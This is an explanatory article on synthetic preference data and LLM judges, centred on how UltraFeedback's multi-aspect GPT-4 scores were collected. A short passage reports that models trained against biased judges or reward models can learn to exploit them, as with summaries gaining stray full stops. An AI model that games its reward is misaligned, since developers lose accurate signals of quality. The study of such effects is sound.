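# Rating AI Answers Aspect by Aspect: UltraFeedback and Multi-Aspect Synthetic Preference Data

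## Background: how preference data trains a language model

Preference data records which of several answers to the same request is better. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use it late in training, once a model can write fluent text and respond to questions. Paid human annotators used to supply the judgements. Since about 2022, a growing share has come from other language models, known as judges, which score or compare the answers. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) presented one of the best-known datasets of this kind, with OpenAI's GPT-4 as the judge.

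After its first training, on a vast body of text, a language model does little except continue text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a large Llama model from Meta that had to complete a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It produced George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the Gregorian calendar. Developers correct most of this behavior by fine-tuning the model on example answers, which produces an SFT (supervised fine-tuning) model. But good examples are expensive to write, and it is much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, so the next stage uses comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) set the pattern for this stage. Researchers at OpenAI collected human comparisons between their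 models' outputs and used them to fine-tune GPT-3, which produced InstructGPT.

### From several answers to one pair

Suppose four models answer the prompt "Why is the sky blue?" and a judge rates the answers 4.5, 4, 3 and 2 out of 5. Most training methods need these scores converted into a preference pair, which is two answers to the same prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. A simple rule is to mark the top answer as chosen and draw the rejected one at random from the rest. This conversion, called binarisation, discards the size of the gap between the scores, so a pair rated 4.5 and 2 is treated the same as a pair rated 4.5 and 4.

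The chosen answer need not be good. If all four explanations of the sky are wrong, the least wrong one still becomes the chosen answer, and a model can learn something from the comparison.

Annotators can also compare two answers directly instead of scoring them, which Lambert describes as the more common practice. Some early projects let people mark how strongly they preferred an answer on an eight-point scale, then reduced that rating to a win or loss before training.

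### Reward models

A reward model is a model trained on preference data to give an answer a number for its quality. Its builders usually take an existing language model and add a small output layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number, written r(answer) here. The training rests on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. It treats each comparison as a noisy contest in which the better answer usually wins:

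P(chosen beats rejected) = sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), squeezes any number z into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the reward model so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible, which amounts to making this loss small on average over all pairs:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the two answers get equal rewards, the formula gives the chosen one a 50% chance of being preferred, and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer's reward is two points higher, that chance rises to 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If its reward is two points lower, the loss is 2.13, and the training step adjusts the model strongly toward reversing the order.

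Only the difference matters. Adding 100 to every reward changes nothing, so a reward of 3 has no meaning on its own, whereas a judge's 3 can have one if written instructions say what a 3 is. In this standard form the reward model also never receives the judge's scores. Whatever the judge made of an answer's truthfulness or helpfulness reaches the reward model only through which answer won. (Some variants of the loss add a margin for strong preferences, which restores a little of the lost detail.)

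The simplest use of a trained reward model is best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from a language model, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest reward.

### PPO and DPO

Unlike best-of-n, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) changes the language model itself. The model writes an answer to a prompt, and the reward model scores it. A second network, the value function, predicts the final score at each point in the answer. PPO makes the words that follow a given point more likely if the actual score is higher than the prediction there, and less likely if it is lower. PPO also limits each update by no longer pushing a word's probability once it has moved a set fraction in the desired direction. The score includes a penalty, weighted by a constant β, for drifting away from the SFT model's probabilities. This penalty matters because the reward model is accurate only on text similar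 to its training data, and a poor answer that is very different from that data can still score highly.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a known result: the problem that PPO solves by trial and error, high reward with a penalty for drift, has an exact solution. In that solution the reward of an answer equals β times the logarithm of how much more probable the trained model makes it than the starting model does, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from another, so the prompt term cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model's own probabilities:

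loss = −log sigmoid(β log[p(chosen)/p₀(chosen)] − β log[p(rejected)/p₀(rejected)])

Here p is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and p₀ is the probability that the starting model gives to it. Each training step raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to that of the rejected one, with the largest changes coming from pairs that the model currently ranks wrongly.

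DPO takes much less computation than PPO because nothing has to generate or score new answers during training. But the model learns only from a fixed stock of answers, often written by other models. Lambert also notes that DPO often lowers the probability of both answers, the rejected one more than the preferred one, and that it is hard to predict what becomes more likely instead. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, trained the same 13-billion-parameter model with each method on five datasets. PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average across their benchmarks, with its largest gain in coding, but 2.5 points lower on truthfulness. The average gap is small enough that many developers accept it in exchange for less computation.

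### Why models replaced human annotators

Both methods need many comparisons, and collecting them from people is slow and expensive. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a single human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, while a judgement from a strong model costs less than a cent. A small contract with a data vendor costs around half a million dollars, and the data may arrive in weekly batches over six weeks. If the developers change their minds about what they want from the model, they have to collect new data.

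In December 2022, Anthropic took the first large step away from human preference labels with *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). The researchers wrote down about ten principles for harmless behaviour. A model used these principles to criticise and revise its own answers to harmful requests, and the researchers fine-tuned a model on the revisions. In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt, and a judge model picked the better one according to a principle from the list. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and used it to train the fine-tuned model further with reinforcement learning. They called this stage "RL from AI Feedback", or RLAIF. The judge model supplied the labels for harmlessness, but people still supplied the labels for helpfulness.

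Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) at Google made the first direct comparison of human and AI preference labels in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They trained one set of models on human preferences and another on preferences from PaLM 2. Human evaluators then compared each set's outputs with those of the SFT model. On summaries, they preferred the model trained on AI labels 71% of the time and the one trained on human labels 73% of the time, a difference small enough to be due to chance. On helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. The researchers estimated that an AI label cost about $0.06 and a human label $0.67.

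Part of those wins came from length, since both trained models wrote longer summaries than the SFT model. After a statistical correction for length, the win rates fell from 71% and 73% to 59% and 61%, and the two kinds of label still performed about equally well. More surprisingly, the final models were equally good even though their reward models differed in accuracy. On held-out human preferences for summaries, the reward model trained on human labels picked the right answer 79.3% of the time, and the one trained on AI labels 74.2%. Accuracy on held-out pairs is therefore fairly loose evidence of a reward model's usefulness.

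In the recipe that spread afterwards, a pool of models writes several answers to each prompt, a judge scores or ranks them, and a rule selects the pair. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the common pattern. The open models Zephyr, Tülu 3 and Olmo 2 all learned from data of this sort. Lambert reports that companies still regard human labels as a serious advantage. His rule of thumb is that human data is noisy with little bias, while AI data has little noise and a lot of bias. Bias is the more serious problem because, unlike noise, it does not average out as a dataset grows.

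### Known biases of judges

Four biases recur. The first to attract attention was answer order. Lee and colleagues asked their judges about each pair twice, swapping the answers the second time. The largest PaLM 2 model picked the same position both times in 18% of cases, and the smallest did so in 56%. They averaged the two verdicts to reduce the bias, and swapping has since become routine.

Newer judges do better on this. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on pairs that should have been judged a tie. He measured bias as the share of verdicts for one side minus the share for the other, so 0 means no bias and 1 means total bias. No model exceeded 0.04 for answer order. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), a test of judges that handle images as well as text, still found large differences between models in how consistent their verdicts were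 when the answers were swapped. The GPT-4 of 2023 may not have been as consistent as its successors.

The judges differed more on length. Soumik paired answers with versions that were nearly three times as long but no better. Llama 3.3 70B leaned towards the longer version (0.44), as did Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.40), while GPT-4o was close to neutral and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned slightly towards the shorter one. Style had the largest effect. When the same content appeared as plain prose and with markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, the judges favoured the formatted version by between 0.10 and 0.76. Readers might also find formatted text easier to use, so Soumik ran a very small check with two human annotators on 30 pairs. They chose the formatted version 57% of the time, well below the 73% to 97% for four of the five judges.

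The fourth bias is self-preference, which *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines as a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of other models. It is the hardest of the four to measure. As *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out, a judge may rate its own text higher simply because the text is better, and strong models tend to serve as both judges and writers.

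A biased judge produces a wrong ranking in an evaluation, but it does more damage in training because the trained model can learn to exploit the bias instead of improving its answers, a danger that *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) stresses. Lee and colleagues may have seen a small case of this with their reward models. After reinforcement learning, summaries often ended in stray full stops and spaces, which the researchers had to remove before showing the summaries to people.

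The preference data therefore depends heavily on what the judge is asked. A developer can ask for one score for the whole answer or for separate scores on named qualities. Separate scores help only if they do more than repeat the judge's general impression, a bias psychologists call the halo effect. Cui and colleagues had GPT-4 rate every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. In a separate prompt, they had it write a critique and give one overall score, so the dataset contains both kinds of judgement on the same answers.

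## The case for splitting one judgement into several

Cui and colleagues asked GPT-4 four narrow questions about each answer instead of one broad one for two main reasons. Narrow questions are less ambiguous, and each can have a written standard for every score from 1 to 5, which keeps the standard the same across answers. Other researchers have added arguments about trade-offs, random error, ties and auditing. Most of these are reasonable, but several are weaker when the alternative is averaging several overall scores for the same answer.

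### A fixed trade between qualities

Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a carpet. One answer is thorough and friendly but makes a false claim about bleach. Another is accurate but lacks detail. A judge that must give each answer one number has to weigh these qualities against each other, and it may weigh them differently on the next question. In *Prosa*, a test of chatbots in Brazilian Portuguese, Malaquias Jr. et al. (2026) argue that this makes single scores hard to reproduce and demands a strong judge. *SESSE* (2026), which proposes a way to break verdicts into criteria, adds that when two judges give different overall verdicts, nobody can tell which quality they disagreed about.

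With separate scores, the developer decides how much each aspect counts, and there is decent evidence that models do this weighing badly. In *DnA-Eval*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had model judges score pairs of answers on three aspects, then combined the scores in two ways. In one, a calculator took a weighted sum, using weights the model had proposed for that question. In the other, the model produced an overall score from its own aspect scores. On a set of summaries, GPT-3.5 agreed with human preferences 60% of the time with the calculator and 43% without it. The calculator did better for almost every judge and benchmark. Since both versions used the same aspect scores, the difference must come from how they were combined.

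A fixed trade-off between aspects can still be a bad one. An answer that gets 5 for instruction following, honesty and helpfulness but 1 for truthfulness has a mean of 4, the same as an answer that gets 4 for everything. Most people would not call those equally good. A judge giving one overall score can give an answer a low score because of a single fault, whereas in a plain average, high scores on the other aspects offset it.

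### Narrow questions and concrete rubrics

Raters can apply almost any standard when asked how good an answer is, but a narrower question, such as whether the answer contains factual errors, can come with instructions on what counts as an error and how many errors warrant a score of 2.

The best-known evidence for splitting a judgement comes from human raters. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) built a DeepMind chatbot called Sparrow. They broke good behaviour into 23 short rules, such as not making threats and not offering financial advice, and asked raters about each rule separately. To test the approach, they collected 1,078 dialogues in which people tried to make a chatbot misbehave. About half targeted a specific rule, and the rest a general rule against harmful statements. Raters then checked the dialogues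 against all the rules, with two people on each rule.

Glaese and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.53 for whether a dialogue broke any of the specific rules and 0.37 for whether it broke the general rule. But the first figure combines answers to many questions, while the second uses only one, so some of the gap may come from the larger number of ratings rather than from the specific rules being more concrete.

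They also trained two classifiers to predict whether a dialogue broke any rule. One received the text of the rules and predicted separately whether each was broken, while the other learned only a general safe or unsafe label. Given one dialogue that broke a rule and one that did not, the first classifier ranked them correctly 85% of the time and the second 77%. With half the training data, the figures were 81% and 69%. The two classifiers also differed in design, so splitting may not account for the whole difference.

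Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, collected both error labels and overall preferences from the same group of workers. The workers read answers that a small model had written from Wikipedia passages. In one task, they marked three types of error in a single answer: irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent phrases; incorrect or unverifiable facts; and missing information. In the other, they compared four answers in pairs and chose the better answer overall in each pair. Each task took about six minutes per question.

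Two workers agreed on 83% of phrases when looking for irrelevance, on 92% of sentences when looking for factual errors, and on 85% of answers when looking for missing information. Wu and colleagues report lower agreement on overall comparisons, and attribute the difference to the more concrete definitions of the individual aspects. Their reward model for completeness picked the right answer in 70.9% of pairs, while the one for overall preference did so in 57.2%, where guessing would get 50%. But each model was tested against its own labels. The completeness labels came from a formula measuring how much each answer's content overlapped with that of a corrected answer, which is probably easier to learn than people's choices.

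The language model trained on the three error types was better overall in 61 of 200 comparisons (30.5%) and worse in 49 (24.5%), with ties in the rest. Chance could easily produce that gap. The model made fewer errors of each type, but splitting the judgement may not be the only reason, because it also received rewards after each phrase or sentence, while the other model received them only at the end of the answer. In a separate experiment on toxic language, with only one quality to judge, rewards after each sentence cut the toxicity score from 0.130 to 0.081. Knowing where a fault lies can evidently help a good deal even without splitting the judgement.

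#### What essay marking suggests

Teachers face the same choice between holistic marking, which gives an essay one grade, and analytic marking, which grades several qualities separately. Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026), in *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, studied 140 English essays, nearly all by Asian learners, that 80 trained raters had marked both ways. The raters agreed most on the holistic grade, with an alpha of 0.297, while the alphas for the ten separate aspects ranged from 0.172 for involvement to 0.278 for accuracy. The 12 most consistent raters also agreed most on the holistic grade, with an alpha of 0.579, compared with 0.409 to 0.542 for the aspects. This fits earlier research in which raters found holistic marking easier and more intuitive.

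These figures are for single aspects, and the mean of ten should be steadier than any one of them. Even so, the result casts some doubt on the claim that narrow questions are easier to answer. It seems to contradict Sparrow and Wu and colleagues, but their raters looked for faults that a person can point to, such as a threat or a false sentence. The essay raters had to score qualities like sophistication and involvement, and splitting a vague question doesn't make it more concrete if the parts are also vague. If that explains the result, truthfulness is a promising quality to judge separately, but helpfulness is less promising because it is nearly as broad as overall quality.

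#### What narrow questions miss

A list of narrow questions can also miss problems. At least 19 of the 566 Sparrow dialogues that targeted the general rule revealed harms that no specific rule covered.

Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, found a similar gap with models as judges. Four models judged whether a reference answer supported a candidate answer fully, partly or not at all, with omissions counting against the candidate. Zhang tested each model with two prompts, one to split the candidate into claims and check each one, and one to give a single verdict using a rubric. On questions that need several-part answers, the single verdict was 7.25 to 15.5 points more accurate for every judge, because checking each claim in an incomplete answer does not reveal what is missing. On common misconceptions, claim-by-claim checking did as well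 or slightly better.

Zhang also tried splitting the reference and looking for each part of it in the candidate. This beat the single verdict by 12.5 to 21.25 points on the several-part questions but used 28% to 29% more tokens. Zhang made the incomplete answers by cutting lists of correct answers in half, which suits this method very well. In a small check with looser labels, claim-by-claim checking did better than the single verdict. Splitting an answer into claims differs from splitting a judgement into qualities, but in both cases the parts have to cover what the developer cares about. The experiment also shows that a single verdict can have a detailed rubric.

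### Averaging out errors

The statistical argument is that a mean of four scores contains less random error than one score. Let the error in a rating be its distance from the score that an ideal judge would give. Suppose that each of k ratings has error variance s², and that the errors in any two of them have correlation r. The variance of the summed errors is then k·s² from the individual ratings plus k(k − 1)·r·s² from the way they move together. Dividing by k² gives the variance for the mean:

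variance of the mean = s²(1 + (k − 1)r)/k

With four ratings and unrelated errors (r = 0), the variance of their average falls to 0.25s², the full benefit of averaging. At r = 0.7 it falls only to 0.775s², about what 1.3 independent ratings would achieve. At r = 0.9 it is 0.925s², so three of the four ratings add almost nothing. Adding more aspects can never bring the variance below r·s².

The r in this formula is the correlation between errors, not between scores. Truthfulness and helpfulness scores should rise together to some extent, because good answers tend to be both. Measured correlations between scores reflect both this real connection and shared error, and they can be high enough that *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which describes a family of open models, considers one aspect a safe substitute for four.

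The halo effect makes the scores likely to share errors, especially when the judge gives them all in one response. For this reason, Li and colleagues used a separate call for each aspect. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) likewise treats scoring one criterion at a time as the main method. Keeping errors separate this way costs more money because each criterion needs its own request to the judge.

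Averaging also double-counts the quality that overlapping aspects share. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) corrects for this by choosing weights that remove the correlations between criteria, which made its judges more accurate. Another weakness is that a plain average gives unreliable ratings the same weight as reliable ones. In *Judging the Judges: Confidence and Disagreement in Rubrics as Rewards*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained models on the scores of several judges and found that a plain average was no better than the best single judge. They did better by giving confident judges more weight and leaving out answers on which the judges strongly disagreed.

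### Fewer ties

A preference pair needs a winner, so a developer has to drop tied answers or choose between them at random. A single score from 1 to 5 has five possible values, while the mean of four such scores has 17, because their sum can be any whole number from 4 to 20.

How much averaging reduces ties again depends on how correlated the aspect scores are. If all five possible scores are equally common and an answer's four scores are unrelated, two answers will tie 20% of the time on one score and just under 10% of the time on the mean of four. But if an answer's four scores are always identical, only five of the 17 possible means occur, and the tie rate stays at 20%.

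Breaking a tie is useful only if the winner tends to be the better answer. A mean of 4.25 can beat a mean of 4 just because one rating was a point too high. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) found that "fine-grained ratings" increased the resolution of rewards and often improved training, but did not consistently make the judge more accurate. If resolution is the only aim, a scale from 1 to 10 also increases it.

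### Audits and new weights

A developer can learn little from an overall score of 3. The answer might be false, or it might be correct but miss half of the request. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, calls this ambiguity a basic limitation of single scores. With separate scores, a developer can check the truthfulness ratings against known facts and, if the ratings are unreliable, replace them and keep the other scores.

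Separate scores also let developers change how much each aspect counts after the judging is done, which an overall score does not, even if the judge repeats it many times. Wu and colleagues trained three versions of their model with the same reward models, lowering the weight on relevance from 0.4 to 0.3 and then to 0.2. Between the first version and the last, the average answer grew by nearly half. The share of sentences that passed the factual check rose from 76% to 86%, while the share of phrases that passed the relevance check fell from 64% to 43%. Each version needed a new training run, but none needed new human feedback.

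All this assumes that a truthfulness score measures truthfulness. Bannò and colleagues asked models only for an overall grade and found that it still correlated strongly with human grades for individual aspects. A judge's score for each aspect could therefore seem accurate while reflecting little more than its general impression.

### People and models as raters

These arguments apply to human raters as well as models. Synthetic data mainly lowers the cost of extra ratings. Human raters also get tired, so Glaese and colleagues let each one check at most five rules per dialogue. A model doesn't have this problem, and its prompt can include a long rubric every time, whereas a person may stop rereading the instructions after the first dozen answers.

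A single judge model is likely to have the same blind spots on all four aspects, whereas a project with human raters can give each aspect to a different person, which should keep the errors fairly independent. If the model has learned a false claim about bleach, it may rate an answer that repeats the claim too highly for both truthfulness and helpfulness.

Models also make it practical to score the same answer repeatedly. A person asked to give an answer an overall score four times will remember the first score, whereas a model starts each call without any memory of earlier ones, so its random errors can differ between calls.

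### The same question asked four times

The strongest objection to splitting is that any gain may come from having more ratings rather than from the aspects. Four aspect scores cost about four times as much as one overall score, and a developer could spend the same money to get the overall score four times. Comparing four aspect scores with a single overall score therefore does not show which of the two caused the gain.

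Averaging repeated scores from the same prompt can make a judge much more accurate without splitting the judgement. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) had GPT-5.4 score answers from 1 to 10 on RewardBench 2, a test for judges in which each question has one correct answer and three worse ones. The judge ranked the correct answer first 71.7% of the time with one score per answer and 81.5% of the time with the average of eight. Averaging three scores gave about 70% of that gain. Eight scores cost only about five times as much as one, because sampling them together means paying for the prompt once. Using four different rubrics would mean paying for four prompts or one long one.

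Much of this gain probably came from breaking ties, which always counted as mistakes and fell from 20.4% to 4.5% of cases. If every tie had been between the correct answer and one other, settling ties by coin toss would have brought the single score to about 82% and the average of eight to about 84%. But one advantage of aspect scores is that they also reduce ties, and here the judge produced fewer ties without scoring separate aspects.

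Lail and Markham also tried adding one sentence to the prompt that told the judge what to focus on, such as factual correctness or valid mathematical reasoning. This raised accuracy by 3.0 points with a single score and by 2.1 points with an average of eight, so a concrete instruction provides a benefit that averaging does not. However, the instruction can also be used when the judge gives only an overall score, and it adds almost no compute.

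Splitting a judgement into aspects reduces noise more than repeating it only if the judge misjudges the aspects in different ways. When a judge answers the same question repeatedly, its random errors tend to cancel, but its misjudgements recur. If misjudgement accounts for half of the error variance, r is 0.5, and by the variance formula four repetitions reduce the variance to 0.625s². If scoring four separate aspects instead lowered r to 0.25, the variance would fall to about 0.44s². With a strong halo effect, r would stay near 0.5 and the two methods would be about equally noisy.

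No published study appears to have compared four fixed aspect scores with four overall scores, using the same judge for both. Li and colleagues found that three aspect scores usually agreed with human preferences more often than one direct score did. GPT-4's agreement rose from 42.4% to 59.1% on one benchmark with ties excluded, but fell from 67.8% to 65.3% on another with ties included. However, the direct score came from a single call, and they acknowledge that their method costs more.

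In *Branch-Solve-Merge Improves Large Language Model Evaluation and Generation*, Saha, Levy and colleagues (2023) had a judge write a list of criteria for each question, compare two answers on each criterion separately, and then merge the results. One baseline was self-consistency, which samples several responses to the same question and takes the most common verdict. With Llama 2 70B as the judge, splitting the judgement raised agreement with people by up to 26 points over the baselines. With GPT-4, it raised agreement by 3 points over the model's ordinary verdicts. This is the best evidence that splitting can beat repetition, at least for a weaker judge, but the criteria were new for each question, so the result may not carry over to four fixed aspects.

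UltraFeedback includes both an overall score and aspect scores for the same answers, but GPT-4 produced them under different conditions. It gave each answer's overall score once, seeing only that answer, and rated all four answers side by side on each aspect. If the aspect scores prove more useful, the reason could be the split, the larger number of ratings or the chance to compare answers.

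## How UltraFeedback was collected and scored

Cui and colleagues built UltraFeedback by collecting prompts, having a varied group of models answer them, and then having GPT-4 score and criticise the answers. Much of the design is meant to separate the quality of an answer from the style of the model that wrote it, because a reward model can learn either one from the same data.

### Prompts from six sources

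The 63,967 prompts come from six public datasets, each chosen because it suits one or two of the four aspects.

| Source | What it contains | Prompts taken | Aspects it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | questions that invite common misconceptions | all | truthfulness, honesty |
| FalseQA | questions with a false premise | the whole training set | truthfulness |
| Evol-Instruct | instructions that a model rewrote to make them harder | 10,000 | instruction following, helpfulness |
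| UltraChat | conversations that models generated | 10,000 | instruction following, helpfulness |
| ShareGPT | conversations with ChatGPT that users shared | 20,000 | instruction following, helpfulness |
| FLAN | older language-processing tasks, phrased as instructions | 3,000 with step-by-step reasoning, plus 10 from each of many other tasks | helpfulness, honesty |

Honesty was the hardest aspect to find prompts for. In UltraFeedback, it means that a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A judge can check this only if it can tell whether the answer is correct, and TruthfulQA and FLAN both come with reference answers.

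GPT-4 scored every answer on all four aspects, whatever the source of the prompt. Many ShareGPT requests have no single correct answer, and for those that do, GPT-4 had to rely on its own knowledge. A truthfulness score also doesn't mean much for a poem or a cover letter. The four scores are therefore likely to be more informative for some prompts than for others.

### Four answers from a pool of 17 models

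Three of the 17 answering models were commercial: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Google's Bard. Ten belonged to the broader Llama family: UltraLM in two sizes, WizardLM and Llama 2 Chat in three sizes each, Vicuna 33B and Alpaca 7B. The other four were MPT-30B, Falcon-40B, StarChat and Pythia-12B. Cui and colleagues picked four models at random for each prompt, which produced 255,864 answers averaging 305 tokens (words or parts of words).

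UltraFeedback uses models of different sizes to help prevent a reward model from learning spurious correlations between style and score. If every answer with a cheerful opening and a numbered list came from a strong model, and every terse answer came from a weak one, a reward model trained on the scores could predict them fairly well from the presence of numbered lists. A language model trained against that reward model would then produce numbered lists whether or not they improved the answer.

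Including several sizes of one model weakens the link between style and score. WizardLM 7B and WizardLM 70B write similarly, but the larger one is right more often, so the same style appears with both low and high scores. This helps mostly across the whole dataset, because two sizes of the same model seldom answer the same prompt. If all 17 models are equally likely to be drawn, at least two of the three Llama 2 Chat models answer the same prompt 12% of the time.

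The separation of style from quality is also incomplete. The GPT models scored best on all four aspects, and the only GPT model in the pool weaker than GPT-4 was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was still strong for 2023. A reward model could therefore still learn that GPT-style text tends to win. Falcon, MPT and Pythia each appear in only one size, so their style can't be separated from their quality. Cui and colleagues do not report a version of the dataset without mixed sizes, so it is unclear how much the mixing helped.

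GPT-4 was the judge and also wrote some of the answers. UltraFeedback drew four of 17 models for each prompt, so GPT-4 should have answered about 24% of the prompts. It then scored its own answers alongside three others, so self-preference may account for part of its high scores.

### A random principle for each answer

To get more variety, Cui and colleagues also put a principle in the answering model's system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's request. They wrote one example principle by hand for each kind of behaviour they wanted and had GPT-4 write ten more based on each. Under the honesty example, the model should use words such as "I guess" and "probably" when it is unsure, and may reply that it doesn't know. Under another, called verbalised calibration, it should end its answer with a percentage showing how confident it is. The helpfulness example calls for accurate,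 relevant, positive and engaging information.

Each prompt source had its own set of suitable principles, and the principle for each answer was drawn at random from that set. This makes UltraFeedback a randomised experiment too. Within one source, any systematic difference between answers written under the honesty principle and those written under the helpfulness principle should come only from the instruction. Comparing answers across sources would be misleading, because the prompts differ too.

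In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) used this experiment to study how recent language models often explain what something is by first saying what it is not. They suspected that asking models to be honest makes this more common. They searched the answers for phrases such as "rather than" and "not X but Y", and compared each principle with the helpfulness principle. Their statistical model controlled for prompt source, answering model and answer length.

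The table gives the odds of finding each phrase in an answer, relative to its odds under the helpfulness principle.

| Phrase | Honesty | Truthfulness | Verbalised calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| not X but Y | 1.34 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| rather than | 1.15 | 1.08 | 0.85 |
| instead of | 1.13 | 1.07 | 0.79 |
| not only X but Y | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.72 |

An odds ratio of 1.34 is a modest effect. If 10% of answers contained "not X but Y" under the helpfulness principle, about 13% would contain it under the honesty principle. The honesty principle also made "not only X but Y" clearly less common. When told to be honest, the models corrected or qualified claims more often and amplified them less. Asking for a confidence percentage did not have this effect, so the general appeal to honesty seems to be the cause, rather than the request to show uncertainty.

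Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than most findings about where a model's style comes from. However, the analysis adjusts for answer length, which the principle may affect, and adjusting for something the treatment affects can distort the estimate. The evidence is also limited to 2023 models and general assistant tasks. The experiment tests an instruction given when the model writes, and Zamaraeva and colleagues leave open whether training on honesty scores has the same effect.

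They also used about 61,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback to check which phrases were more common in the answers that GPT-4 scored highly. With length held constant, answers containing "rather than" were no more likely to be chosen (an odds ratio of 0.99), but answers containing "not only X but Y" were (1.39). The honesty principle therefore discouraged a phrase that was more common in winning answers. This is only a correlation, since answers with the phrase may have been better in other ways, but it suggests that a principle can affect an answer's score by changing the answer's wording as well as its content.

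### How GPT-4 gave the aspect scores

For each prompt, GPT-4 received a separate request for each aspect. Each request contained the prompt, all four answers and the rubric for that aspect, and GPT-4 returned a score from 1 to 5 and a short reason for each answer. Scoring four answers on four aspects produced 16 scores per prompt, or just over a million in total.

Cui and colleagues list four techniques for making the scores more reliable: decomposition, standard, reference and rationale. Decomposition is the split into four aspects, and the standard is the rubric's description of each score. Reference concerns how GPT-4 reads the answers, and rationale concerns what it has to write.

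"Reference" means that GPT-4 rates all four answers in the same prompt, so it can compare each one with the others. A judge that sees an answer alone might give it a 3 in one call and a 4 in the next. Seeing all four together lets it apply the same standard to each. But the scores also become partly relative. A mediocre answer may get a 4 next to three bad ones and a 2 next to three excellent ones, which makes scores harder to compare across prompts. This matters little for preference pairs, because both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt. A more serious concern is that when answers are shown together, their order can affect the scores.

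"Rationale" is the requirement to give a reason. Cui and colleagues describe this as a form of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. Because a language model writes from left to right, a reason can influence the score only if it comes first. In the paper's printed example, the rating generally appears above the reason. If GPT-4 wrote them in that order, the reasons are useful for auditing the scores but probably did little to improve them.

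That example comes from ShareGPT. A user asked for the general consensus on the best time to take vitamin D supplements, and GPT-4 rated the four answers for instruction following:

| Answering model | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-40B | two sentences recommending the morning or afternoon | 3 |
| GPT-4 | two short paragraphs, mainly recommending a meal with healthy fats | 4 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | a greeting, a numbered list of four guidelines and several reminders | 5 |
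| UltraLM-13B | three paragraphs on timing, dosage and individual factors | 5 |

GPT-4 did not favour its own answer here. It marked down both its own answer and Falcon's for lack of detail, even though the user had asked only for the consensus. The short answers arguably followed the instruction at least as well as the long ones. A single example can't establish a bias, but it shows how a preference for length could affect a score meant to measure something else.

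### The critique prompt and the overall score

The overall score comes from a separate request, in which GPT-4 saw one answer at a time. It had to act as a teacher and give specific advice on how to improve the answer, without revealing a correct one, and then rate the answer's overall quality from 1 to 10. The main purpose was to collect the critiques, which average 143 tokens and which Cui and colleagues used to train a model that criticises answers.

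The prompt for the overall score includes instructions to consider helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following, but it leaves the weighting of these four qualities to GPT-4.

The two kinds of score differ in several other ways. The critique prompt explains only that 1 is the worst score and 10 the best, whereas the aspect rubrics describe every step. On the other hand, GPT-4 wrote its critique before giving the overall score, and it had ten steps to choose from instead of five. The rubrics and the view of all four answers should help the aspect scores, while the written reasoning and the finer scale should help the overall score. (The first release also contained some faulty overall scores.)

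### Agreement with people

Cui and colleagues tested GPT-4's judgement on 400 pairs of answers. Three undergraduate and graduate students independently marked each pair as a win, a tie or a loss for one of the answers. Random guessing among these three verdicts would produce 33% agreement.

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 with a single annotator, on average | 59.7% |
| One annotator with another, on average | 56.1% |
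| GPT-4 with the majority of the three annotators | 68.6% |

GPT-4 agreed with the annotators about as often as they agreed with each other (59.7% versus 56.1%). With 400 pairs, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way, so the difference means little. Both figures are also fairly low. GPT-4's agreement with the annotators was 40% of the way from chance to perfect agreement, and the annotators' agreement with each other was 34% of the way.

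Agreement with the majority is higher because voting removes some of the individual annotators' mistakes. It may also be higher because a majority exists only when at least two annotators agree, and those pairs are probably easier to judge. Cui and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 reflects collective preferences better than individual ones. That is plausible, but any reasonably accurate judge would agree more with a majority vote than with a single annotator.

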